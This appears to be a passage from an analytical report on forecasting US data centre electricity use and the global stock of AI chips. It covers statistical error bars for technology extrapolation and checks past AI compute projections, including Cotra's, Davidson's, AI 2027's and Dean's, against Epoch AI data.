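A 2016 report by Shehabi, Koomey, Masanet and colleagues estimated that US data centres used 70 TWh in 2014 and projected 73 TWh for 2020. The follow-up, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), found that use stayed at about 60 TWh until 2016, then rose to 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Growth averaged 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023, the rate that Huber and Mills's forecast had required two decades earlier.

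The starting level was wrong too. Berkeley Lab (2025) gives a revised 2014 figure of 58 TWh, 17% below the original. One cause was that the researchers had estimated the power of a small group of very large servers by extending an old growth rate for many years, and manufacturers never shipped servers that used so much. The high starting level made the error in growth look smaller. The 2018 figure of 76 TWh is only slightly above the 73 TWh projected for 2020, but it is 31% above the corrected 2014 figure. The researchers had expected growth of 4% from 2014 to 2020.

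The main cause was AI. From 2017, companies installed enough servers with graphics processors to affect total electricity use, because these servers draw far more power than ordinary ones. Ordinary servers also grew in number. The latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), counts 16.3 million servers of all kinds in 2018 and 30.9 million in 2024, of which 4.2 million had AI chips. The number without AI chips therefore grew by more than 60% in six years. In 2016 the researchers had expected server shipments to keep growing by only 3% a year.

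By 2018 electricity use was above all the alternative scenarios, because these varied only efficiency. In them, operators removed unused servers, improved cooling or moved more work to large data centres, and each change lowered electricity use. No scenario had demand growing faster than expected.

The 2016 report warned that the plateau might be only a pause before growth resumed. The improvements of the 2010s had limits, because cooling can't use less than zero electricity and a server can't run at more than 100% of its capacity, and the report said these limits might be close. But the warning appears in a section on future research, so a reader who took only the projection would have missed it. Extending the same slow growth to 2023 would have given about 75 TWh, less than half of the actual figure.

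National totals would not have revealed the rise in data centre demand either. Data centres used 118 TWh more in 2023 than in 2014, and that increase was only about 3% of the country's electricity use. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025), a report funded by Nvidia, found no explosive growth in national demand, and total use was lower in 2023 than in 2022. Slow growth in national sales was good evidence against Mills in 2000, because he claimed that computers were taking over the grid, but it is weak evidence against a tripling in an industry that starts at 1.5% of the total.

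### Why the forecasts failed in both directions

The electricity that computing uses is a ratio:

electricity = computing work ÷ work per unit of electricity

Both numbers on the right grow quickly. From 2010 to 2018 each rose by about 25% a year worldwide, so their ratio hardly changed, and the industry would have seemed predictable to a forecaster who saw only the ratio. The table shows how the ratio changes over five years if either growth rate changes.

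| Growth of computing work | Growth of efficiency | Growth of electricity use | Electricity use after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% a year | 24% a year | 1% a year | 1.04x |
| 25% a year | 15% a year | 9% a year | 1.5x |
| 40% a year | 24% a year | 13% a year | 1.8x |
| 40% a year | 15% a year | 22% a year | 2.7x |

Forecasts of household electricity use have less of this problem, because neither the number of refrigerators nor their efficiency changes by 25% in a year.

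The two growth rates also affect each other. Koomey, Schmidt and Das argue that data centre operators focused on efficiency after their electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, and that the AI industry began to do the same once it ran into shortages. If so, rapid growth in electricity use tends to prompt efficiency improvements that slow it. But AI developers have mostly used more efficient chips to train larger models, which keeps electricity use rising. Improvements in chip efficiency have also slowed. The work a computer can do per unit of electricity at full speed doubled every 1.6 years until 2000 (about 54% growth a year) and every 2.6 years afterwards (about 31%).

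In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a presentation of the LBNL results, Smith (2025) estimates that orders and construction already under way can guide forecasts for only three or four years, less time than it takes to build many power plants.

### Converting between power and compute

The world's data centres used about 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, but did more than six times as much work. Using electricity to track computing would have missed most of that growth. A forecaster who predicted the work correctly but assumed constant efficiency would have expected electricity use to rise about sixfold. Any conversion between power and compute therefore needs a forecast of efficiency.

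If the energy efficiency of AI chips improves 1.26x a year, as Dean assumes, a gigawatt of new chips five years from now would provide 3.2 times as much compute as a gigawatt of new chips today. At 1.15x a year it would provide twice as much, and at 1.35x, 4.5 times as much. A forecaster who knew exactly how many gigawatts the industry would have could therefore still be wrong about compute by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. The same uncertainty affects forecasts that start with the number of chips and calculate the power they need.

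How much electricity installed chips consume depends on how heavily they are used. In one scenario for AI servers that run trained models, Smith and colleagues raised the servers' idle power from 20% to 30% of the maximum and their average workload from 20% to 30% of capacity. This increased total data centre electricity use by 20.6% without any change in the chips. An analyst estimating the number of chips from electricity use alone might therefore have overestimated it by about a fifth.

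Forecasters make a larger error if they mistake capacity for consumption. US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of 22 GW. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of the grid capacity they request, because they need backup equipment and time for maintenance. At that rate, 22 GW of consumption corresponds to about 44 GW of grid connections, and a forecaster who assumed that chips draw all 44 GW would double the estimate of compute.

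Converting between power and compute is most reliable for a single site where the number and type of chips are known. The H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed about 1.7 kilowatts each, including cooling, so a similar site drawing 100 MW would hold about 59,000 of them. To project compute for a whole country several years ahead, it is better to start from chip counts and use power to check whether that many chips could be run.

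## How wide should the error bars on an extrapolation be?

Forecasts for solar panels, processors and data centres were wrong for different reasons, and nobody can list in advance everything that could make a forecast for AI chips wrong. Researchers have instead measured how far simple extrapolations missed across dozens of technologies, and they use the typical miss to estimate how far a new extrapolation might be off. For the stock of AI chips five years ahead, this method gives a typical error of about a factor of two in either direction and a 95% range of at least a factor of four each way.

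### Progress with time or with output

Forecasters of technology costs mostly use one of two formulas. Moore's law, in its general form, has the cost of a product falling by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 from data on airplanes, has it falling by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

Moore's law: cost = starting cost × e^(−a × years)

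Wright's law: cost = cost of the first unit × (total units made)^(−w)

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these and four other formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasts: for each year in a series, they fitted a formula to the earlier data only, predicted the later years, and compared the predictions with what happened.

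Wright's law made the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. One formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas.

The two laws nearly tied because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose a product gets 10% cheaper every year while the total number ever made grows 30% a year. That total doubles every 2.6 years, during which the price falls 24%. A forecaster can describe the price decline as 10% per year or 24% per doubling, and both give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing 30% a year.

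Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose the 1.35x yearly gain in chip efficiency in Dean's forecast came entirely from experience, while the total area of AI chips ever made grew 1.65x a year. If that growth fell to 1.25x, the efficiency gain would fall to 1.14x a year under Wright's law but stay at 1.35x under Moore's law. After five years, the two projections of compute would differ by a factor of 2.3. Under Wright's law, a slowdown in building factories reduces both the number of chips made and the yearly gain in their efficiency.

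The historical data can't settle which law is right. Alberth (2008) found Wright's law far superior, but Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found the two about equal on 51 products. They also showed that Wright's law forecasts better when past production growth has been erratic, because the forecaster can then see how costs responded. In most of their series, production growth had been too smooth for that. Their test of Wright's law also used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

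Both laws describe costs, but a compute projection describes a quantity. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, though the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. A forecaster can therefore use the same mathematics to project a stock of chips, but with less evidence that it works.

### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of such an extrapolation should be. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, so each year it changes by a fixed trend plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, which means that after a bad year, progress resumes from the worse level and doesn't return to the old trend line.

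The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average t years ahead. The error then has two parts:

error = t × (true trend − estimated trend) + the sum of the next t shocks

Each future shock has variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so the sum of t shocks has variance K²t. The average of m past changes has variance K²/m. Multiplying an estimate by t multiplies its variance by t², so the error in the trend contributes K²t²/m. Past shocks cause the error in the trend and future shocks cause the rest. The two parts are therefore independent, and their variances add:

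variance of the log error = K²(t + t²/m)

The t inside the brackets represents future shocks, and more data doesn't reduce it. The t²/m represents uncertainty about the trend, which shrinks as the record gets longer. The two are equal when t equals m, so if a forecast looks further ahead than the data go back, a misjudged trend is likely to cause more of the error than new shocks. The estimated trend also depends only on the first and last observations, because everything between them cancels out of the average, so one unusual starting year can shift the whole forecast.

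If K = 0.2, a typical year's growth is about 20% above or below the trend. For a forecast five years ahead based on five yearly changes, the variance is 0.04 × (5 + 5) = 0.4. The standard deviation is 0.63, and e^0.63 is about 1.9, so about two-thirds of outcomes should fall within a factor of 1.9 of the forecast. The factor is 1.7 with 15 yearly changes and would still be 1.6 with unlimited data.

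These figures assume the forecaster knows K. In practice, the forecaster estimates K from the same few observations, and a calm period makes it look smaller than it is. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails when data are scarce. In the example, the 95% range then extends to a factor of 5.8 with five yearly changes and 3.0 with 15.

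### What happened on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

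They attributed the excess to correlated shocks. In the data, one year of unusually fast progress tended to follow another, so shocks added up more than they cancelled out. In the corrected model, each year's change includes a fraction of the previous year's shock. A fraction of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every horizon. Using that fraction raises the factor in the example from 1.9 to 2.2 with five yearly changes, and from 1.7 to 2.0 with 15.

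The researchers chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors. When they estimated the fraction directly from each technology's own record, the average was only about 0.25, so the higher figure probably also compensates for other faults in the model, such as changes in the trend. Real forecasts face those changes too, which is a reason to use 0.63 for forecasting, but it is weaker evidence that shocks are so strongly correlated.

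Forecast errors kept shrinking as the researchers lengthened the record used for each forecast from 4 yearly changes to 16, about as they would if each technology's trend were constant. For most technologies, then, discarding old data to concentrate on the latest trend would have made forecasts worse.

In one respect, the sample was easier to forecast than the technologies a real forecaster faces. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full history, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. Nuclear power had looked promising when it was new, and a forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude it. Even among the remaining technologies, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than predicted.

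### The same calculation for AI chips

We can estimate K for AI compute from Epoch AI's series for the total computing power of Nvidia's chips. From the end of 2018 to the end of 2024, this total grew by factors of 2.1, 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 1.7 and 2.7 in successive years. The average factor is 2.3, and the standard deviation of the factors' logarithms is 0.18.

A second estimate of K uses chip sales. Epoch AI's data on all the major designers put sales at 0.07 million H100e in the third quarter of 2022, then 0.39, 1.36 and 3.89 million in the third quarters of the next three years. These figures give a K of 0.32. The data include some designers only from 2024, but Nvidia's sales alone give almost the same result. The table compares what these values of K imply for a forecast five years ahead.

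| Basis of the estimate | K | Yearly changes | Typical error | Typical error with correlated shocks | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.20 | 5 | 1.9x | 2.2x | 5.8x |
| Example | 0.20 | 15 | 1.7x | 2.0x | 3.0x |
| Nvidia stock, 2018 to 2024 | 0.18 | 6 | 1.7x | 2.0x | 4.1x |
| Sales of all AI chips, 2022 to 2025 | 0.32 | 3 | 3.2x | 4.2x | about 150x |

The typical error is one standard deviation, and the 95% range assumes uncorrelated shocks. Three yearly changes hardly constrain K, so the range extends 150x in either direction, which makes it useless. Anyone who gives a narrow range for AI chip sales in 2030 must therefore be using evidence other than the sales record.

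If shocks are uncorrelated, a projection of the stock of Nvidia chips is typically off by a factor of 1.2 after one year, 1.5 after three and 2.6 after ten. Extending growth of 2.3x a year from the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025 gives about 1 billion at the end of 2030. With correlated shocks, the one-standard-deviation range around that projection is roughly 0.5 to 2 billion.

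In a small hindcast on the same series, a forecaster at the end of 2022 would have had four yearly changes to work from, and would have estimated growth at 2.4x a year with a typical two-year error of 1.2x. The forecast for the end of 2024 would have been about 25% too high, which is only slightly more than the typical error, though this is just one forecast.

The value of 0.18 is probably too low. It depends heavily on 2023, when the stock in this series grew only 1.7x, and without that year K would be 0.10. But Epoch AI's later sales data show a surge in 2023, so the two series disagree about the year that affects K most. The stock is also a running total, which smooths out swings in yearly production. And Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. K was 0.15 for solar panels (whose cost fell about 10% a year), 0.24 for transistors and 0.83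 for DNA sequencing. Their fitted line would give a K of about 0.65 for something that changes as fast as the Nvidia stock, which would make the typical five-year error a factor of seven. The line describes costs, however, and DNA sequencing is their only example with such a rapid trend, so the 0.65 is only a warning that K could be well above 0.18.

Published ranges for a growth rate leave out some of the uncertainty in an extrapolation. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales and estimated growth of 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7x to 4.1x. After five years of growth at those rates, the ends of the interval are each about a factor of three from the central projection. But the interval describes only how well the line fits past sales, and this kind of regression assumes that sales return to the line after every shock. Using later data, Epoch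 AI puts growth since 2024 at about 2.5x a year, below the lower end of the interval.

### When the trend itself changes

The formula assumes a constant trend, but AI chip production has not followed one. A forecast that extended the sixfold growth of 2023 for two years would have overestimated quarterly additions by a factor of nearly six.

Farmer and Lafond don't model such breaks, but several of their series contain them, so the errors they measured include the effects. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. Error bars that use the correlation of 0.63 therefore already allow for ordinary changes in trend. They don't allow for something like an invasion of Taiwan, because no technology in the sample depended as heavily on a single manufacturer as AI chips do.

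A random walk also has no ceiling, and it treats growth above and below the trend as equally likely however large the stock has become. At 2.3x a year, 16 million H100e would become 66 billion in ten years. Even if chips became 1.26x more energy-efficient each year, as Dean assumes, running them would take roughly three times as much electricity as the world now generates. The formula's central forecast is therefore implausible ten years out, and widening the error bars doesn't fix that. The formula is more useful over three to five years, though even then slower growth than the trend should get more weight than faster growth.

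### Learning from a forecaster's own errors

Even when a published projection rests on a detailed model with no K to estimate, forecasters can calculate its error bars if the same organisation has published similar projections for many years. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) does this for the EIA's Annual Energy Outlook. It collects the errors of past projections, groups them by how many years ahead they were made, and uses the spread of each group as the range around a new projection. For example, if the errors of past five-year projections had a standard deviation of 10%, a new five-year projection of 100 would have a range of 90 to 110, which should contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time.

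To test the method, they built ranges from the errors known at an earlier date and compared those ranges with what happened next. Their score penalises forecasts that put little probability near the outcome, so ranges that are too narrow or needlessly wide both score badly. A normal distribution fitted to past errors did comparatively well across many energy quantities and beat the ranges implied by the EIA's own scenarios.

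The result makes sense given how agencies construct scenarios. A modeller picks a few inputs, such as oil prices or economic growth, and moves each by an amount that seems reasonable. The range therefore leaves out errors from everything the modeller held fixed. Past forecast errors include those too, whether or not anyone understands their cause.

Past errors are a less reliable guide when there are few of them or most are in the same direction. Twenty editions don't give twenty independent errors, because one surprise can affect many of them. When nearly all the errors are in the same direction, as with the EIA's coal projections, a range centred on the latest projection is wide enough but in the wrong place. A forecaster could shift the range by the average past error, but that fails once the bias ends, as it would have for the IEA's solar forecasts in 2026.

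No organisation has published comparable projections of AI compute for long enough to use this method. Until one has, forecasters must base their error bars on forecasts of other technologies. One option is the roadmap record, where the 1994 edition was off by about one year for every three years ahead. Forecasting organisations could make the method possible for AI compute by keeping old projections public and using the same units in every edition.

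### Experts against formulas

Most compute projections include expert judgement, such as Dean's estimate that suppliers would expand faster than they had announced. Experts know about orders, factory plans and export controls, none of which appear in a growth rate. This knowledge may or may not improve their forecasts.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked two kinds of forecast against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies: probability ranges that experts had given in earlier surveys, and forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws that used only data from before the forecast date. The formulas did better overall, and their median forecasts were closer. But both the experts and the formulas underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. For 2030, the experts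 generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas.

Experts have also erred in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They warn that experts share information, follow each other and may have a stake in the result. Their own forecast for solar modules gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013, and they thought individual experts' ranges in one survey looked narrow by comparison. Another survey's estimates for 2030 were similar to theirs. They recommend using expert forecasts and extrapolation side by side.

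How to combine expert judgment with the random-walk formula probably depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Existing orders largely determine next year's chip supply, so someone who knows them should beat a random walk. Experts did badly at forecasting energy costs, but that is a poor comparison for such short forecasts. For 2030, experts have little information beyond the growth record, so a range narrower than the formula's needs a specific reason, such as a physical limit on production.

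### Why nobody can see the ceiling early

Every technology's growth eventually slows. Forecasters often draw this as an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling the technology has reached:

yearly growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current level ÷ ceiling)

Early on, the ceiling hardly affects growth because the current level is so far below it. Suppose the initial rate is 0.8, or about 2.2x a year. An analyst who thinks the world will eventually have 20 times as many chips as now expects growth of 2.14x this year, while one who thinks it will have 100 times as many expects 2.21x. If K is 0.2, they would need nearly forty years of growth at these rates before the standard error of the average growth rate shrank to the difference between their expected rates.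 The first analyst's ceiling would have visibly slowed growth long before then, so they would find out who was right only once the slowdown had begun.

Noise makes the problem worse, because a few slow years look just like an approaching ceiling. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that the usual ways of fitting an S-curve put the ceiling too low on average. This bias can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible, and the estimates also vary widely. The bias is one more reason solar forecasts kept coming in too low, at least for forecasters who fitted such curves.

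He addresses this problem by drawing on data from other technologies. Across 120 historical cases, he finds that growth typically follows an asymmetric S-curve with a similar shape, and he uses this pattern to forecast technologies that are still early in their growth. The resulting ranges are wide because early data reveal little. For solar power in 2050, the median forecast is about 80 petawatt-hours (PWh) a year, with a 90% range of 13 to 470 PWh.

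A group led by Avi Jakhmola and Jessica Jewell at Chalmers University of Technology instead uses countries that adopted wind and solar power early to show what may happen in those that started later. Chalmers's *Computational “time machine” shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target* reports that the group studied more than 200 countries and found long periods of fairly steady growth separated by sudden spurts, often after a change in policy. A smooth S-curve misses these spurts. The group simulated 13,000 possible worlds, from the slowest expansion to the fastest, and trained a machine learning model on them to predict the global outcome from early national trends.

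The university reports that the model outperforms existing projection methods. When the researchers gave it only data up to 2015, it correctly predicted what has happened since. That is a better test than fitting past data, but it covers about ten years of a single history, and the projections run to 2050. The model projects that solar will supply about 21% of the world's electricity in 2050 (central range 15 to 29%) and onshore wind about 26% (20 to 34%).

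These projections are hard to reconcile with Wagenvoort's. Even if the world's electricity generation doubled from a little over 30 PWh a year, solar's 21% share would be about 13 PWh, at the bottom of his range. With the same doubling, the Chalmers figure for wind would be about 16 PWh, well above his median of 5 PWh. Both methods are recent, draw on many histories, and did well on past data. Solar and wind also have far longer records than AI chips. The gap between the two forecasts is therefore a better measure of the uncertainty about a ceiling than the range either gives.

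Neither method is easy to apply to AI compute. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips and buy them from the same few suppliers, so there are no early adopters whose growth has already levelled off. Forecasters could fit Wagenvoort's curves to the chip stock, but the result would depend almost entirely on the other technologies. Those who expect a slowdown instead estimate the ceiling using evidence other than the growth data, as *Europe 2031* does by counting lithography machines.

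## How have past projections of AI compute turned out?

Forecasters borrow error bars from other technologies because AI compute has a short history, but a handful of projections are now old enough to check. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) described very fast growth that ended almost immediately. In 2022, *AI and Compute*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that rising costs would end that growth. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report and Tom Davidson's 2023 model projected slower growth in compute than occurred. Dean's projection of the number of chips in the world at the end of 2025 was within about 10% of the number sold, partly because two errors cancelled out.

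| Projection | Made in | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend continues, and the largest training run doubles every 3.4 months | 2018 | Little or no growth from late 2017 to 2020 | Hundreds of times too high by 2020 |
| CSET: cost ends this trend | 2022 | Compute grew 4x to 5x a year instead of 10x | Right |
| Cotra and Davidson: physical training compute grows 1.9x to 2.8x a year | 2020 and 2023 | 3.6x to 5x a year | Too low |
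| Cotra and Davidson: algorithms improve 1.3x a year | 2020 and 2023 | About 3x a year | Too low |
| TSMC: packaging capacity grows 1.6x a year | By early 2025 | Probably about 2x in 2025 | Too low |
| Four large buyers: their spending rises 42% in 2025 | Early 2025 | About 70% | 1.2x too low |
| Dean: 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 | April 2025 | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running | 1.1x too low for chips sold, 1.1x to 1.5x too high for chips running |
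| Dean: xAI has 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025 | April 2025 | 0.6 million | 2.4x too high |
| AI 2027: the largest training run keeps growing | April 2025 | Probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5's in 2025 | Probably too high |

### A trend that had already ended

OpenAI estimated that the compute used to train well-known AI systems doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2017, rising more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition program, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a 7-fold increase.

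Much of the increase came from using more chips at once. Until 2014 most researchers trained on one to eight graphics processors. From 2014 to 2016 large projects used 10 to 100, and then new methods and specialised chips raised the limit again. In 2018 the hardware for the largest runs still cost less than $10 million, so a big company could afford ten times as much, but it could not keep increasing its spending tenfold for long. If the hardware cost $5 million at first, compute grew tenfold a year and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, a single run would need $1 trillion of hardware after six years, which was OpenAI's figure for the world's yearly hardware budget.

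Growth stopped much sooner than that. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by OpenAI's figures, which were accurate to within a factor of two or three. Within that margin, GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took the same amount. On the old trend, the largest training run of mid-2020 would have used about 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Growth then resumed, and Epoch AI now reports that training compute for leading language models grows 4x to 5x a year. The measured rate depends heavily on the starting point. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, the record for training compute rose only 2.9x a year.

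OpenAI wrote that past growth couldn't show how long the trend would continue, but that ruling out a few more years of it would be a mistake. Within two months, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast. The trend had been over for about four years when CSET argued that cost would end it. Cost ended only the tenfold growth, and developers kept raising their spending on the largest runs about 2.6x a year. Anyone who took CSET's argument to mean that compute would soon level off would therefore have underestimated its growth.

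### Two models that expected slower growth

Cotra estimated when a developer could afford the compute to train an AI that would transform the economy. Davidson kept this framework and added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. According to a summary by Open Philanthropy, which published his model, training an AI that can do every task takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20% of them, and the median simulation crosses that gap in three years.

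John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with later data in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). Scott Alexander then used the comparison to assess both models in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Both took their figures for actual growth from Epoch AI, but their numbers differ.

| Yearly growth | Model, per Crox | Actual, per Crox | Models, per Alexander | Actual, per Alexander |
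|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 1.9x | 4x | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3x | 1.3x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 2.5x | 12x | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The models' figures for physical compute are effective compute divided by algorithmic progress. Alexander's 3.6x for the models may be a mistake, since he gives the same number for the actual growth of physical compute. Crox lists the default settings of the interactive version of Davidson's model, and these settings may also differ from the values in the two reports.

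Algorithmic progress caused about three-quarters of the miss by Alexander's figures and about half by Crox's, and physical compute caused the rest. These shares are measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. Over five years, the models' growth rates would underestimate physical training compute by a factor of about 4 on Alexander's figures and about 40 on Crox's. Both misses are large compared with the random-walk formula's 95% range for the stock of Nvidia chips five years ahead, which was about a factor of 4. However, training compute can change faster than the stock because developers choose how many of their chips to use for one run.

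Physical training compute is the product of spending, the compute each dollar buys, and the length of the training run. Alexander considers both models close on spending and price. The default settings Crox lists were further off. In those settings, the world economy grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing grows 19%, and the share of that computing used for training grows 55%. Training spending therefore rises 1.9x a year, whereas companies actually raised it about 2.5x. Hardware efficiency also improves very slowly in the settings, compared with 35 to 60% a year in Epoch AI's data.

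Neither model allowed for longer training runs. Epoch AI's headline estimates at the time had spending growing 2.6x a year and compute growing 4.6x. If each dollar buys 1.35x as much compute every year, the remaining 1.3x a year probably comes from longer runs. Runs can't keep lengthening at that rate, because a four-month run would become a 15-month run within five years.

Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress. She started from a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7x a year. She assumed slower progress than this, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at an AI that could transform the economy. This adjustment caused only about a third of her error on algorithms, since even 1.7x a year is far below 3x. Alexander attributes the rest to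 the choice of task, because researchers had already found the easy improvements for recognising images, while the most advanced AI systems still had plenty of room to improve.

The 3x estimate is also uncertain. Crox mentions critics who think Epoch AI overestimates algorithmic progress, and he uses 1.5x a year in a conservative scenario. If 1.5x is right, the models' 1.3x was nearly correct, and their error was smaller and came mostly from physical compute.

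Growth rates explain only part of why the models gave such late dates. Correcting them moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, and Crox got the rest of his revision by lowering the amount of compute required. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* similarly argues that estimating this requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The models were also overconfident about growth. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Cotra had entered important growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges. This may be why her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in 2026.

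### AI 2027 after nine months

In February 2026, AI Futures Project checked 15 numerical predictions for 2025 from its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress was 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace when each category counts equally. Counting each prediction equally raises the average to 75%, because seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on pace and did better than the other categories.

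The possible exception was the largest training run. The forecasters' best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very unsure, because companies reveal so little about training. This matters for timelines that depend on training compute, because the world's chip supply and a company's share of it can both grow as projected while the company uses the extra compute for something else. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs.

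Whether Dean's projection for the world's chips was too high or too low depends on which count one uses. He projected 18 million H100e for the end of 2025. Epoch AI released its database of chip sales on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100e, so the projection seemed up to 20% too high. But the Nvidia data ran only to October. In May 2026 Epoch AI put sales at about 16 million H100e by the end of September and 20 million by the end of December, which made the projection 10% too low.

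However, Dean forecast the compute "available", which could also mean chips that are installed and running. Epoch AI's range for those is 12 to 16 million, so on that reading his forecast was 13% to 50% too high.

### A high start and slow growth

The small error for 2025 obscures two larger errors. The table compares Dean's figures with Epoch AI's. The Epoch AI figures for 2023 come from the quarterly estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from the later totals.

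| Million H100e | Dean | Epoch AI | Dean's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced or sold in 2023 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6x too high |
| Stock at end of 2023 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5x too high |
| Produced or sold in 2024 | 5 | about 5 | close |
| Stock at end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.3x too high |
| Produced or sold in 2025 | 11 | 13 | 1.2x too low |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 1.1x too low |

Only Dean's 2025 figures were forecasts. His figures for 2023 and 2024 were estimates of past years, and his stock figures for those years were less accurate than the one for 2025. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's sales before 2022 and those of several other designers before 2024. Google's chips explain most of the gap in 2023 production. Dean and Epoch AI nearly agree on Nvidia, at 1.2 and 1.1 million H100e respectively. Dean attributed the other 0.8 million in his estimate mostly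 to Google, but Epoch AI counts only 0.2 million for Google.

Dean's stock for the end of 2024 was therefore 1.27 times Epoch AI's. He expected it to grow 2.1x in 2025, but it tripled, so his growth factor was only 0.71 of the actual one. The errors multiply:

1.27 × 0.71 = 0.90

With the correct starting level and the same growth rate, Dean would have projected 14 million H100e, which is 29% below the number sold and less accurate than his actual forecast.

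Dean's forecast for OpenAI has the same two errors. He estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI later estimated 386,000. He expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4x a year, but OpenAI's grew 4.5x in 2025. His starting level and growth rate give 1.56 million H100e for the end of 2025, about 10% below Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million.

For some other companies, the errors did not cancel. Adding Dean's projected purchases for 2025 to his estimates for 2024 gives 4 million H100e for Google (Epoch AI's figure is about 5 million), 2.7 million for Meta (about 2.3 million) and 1.5 million for xAI (about 0.6 million). Dean based the xAI figure on the company's announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers. He was more accurate on China, whose share of the world's compute he expected to stay at around 12%. Bogaart and colleagues report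 that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 is now there.

### Where the forecast stands in late 2026

If the stock had kept tripling, it would have reached 60 million H100e at the end of 2026, and Dean's projection of 40 million would have been a third too low. But growth has slowed since 2025. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales are growing 2.5x a year. Quarterly sales were roughly 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, so if they keep growing at that rate, total sales will reach about 49 million by the end of 2026. Dean's figure would then be almost a fifth too low for chips sold. About 39 million would be running if installation takes one quarter, and 31 million if it takes two, so Dean's figure would be between 3% and 30% too high for chips running.

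Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large sites operating or under construction in July 2026 represent about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100e, which is already more than Dean projected for December and well above the roughly 31 million that the sales trend implies had been sold by the end of June. The 12 million may include unfinished sites that the 27% excludes, which could explain the gap.

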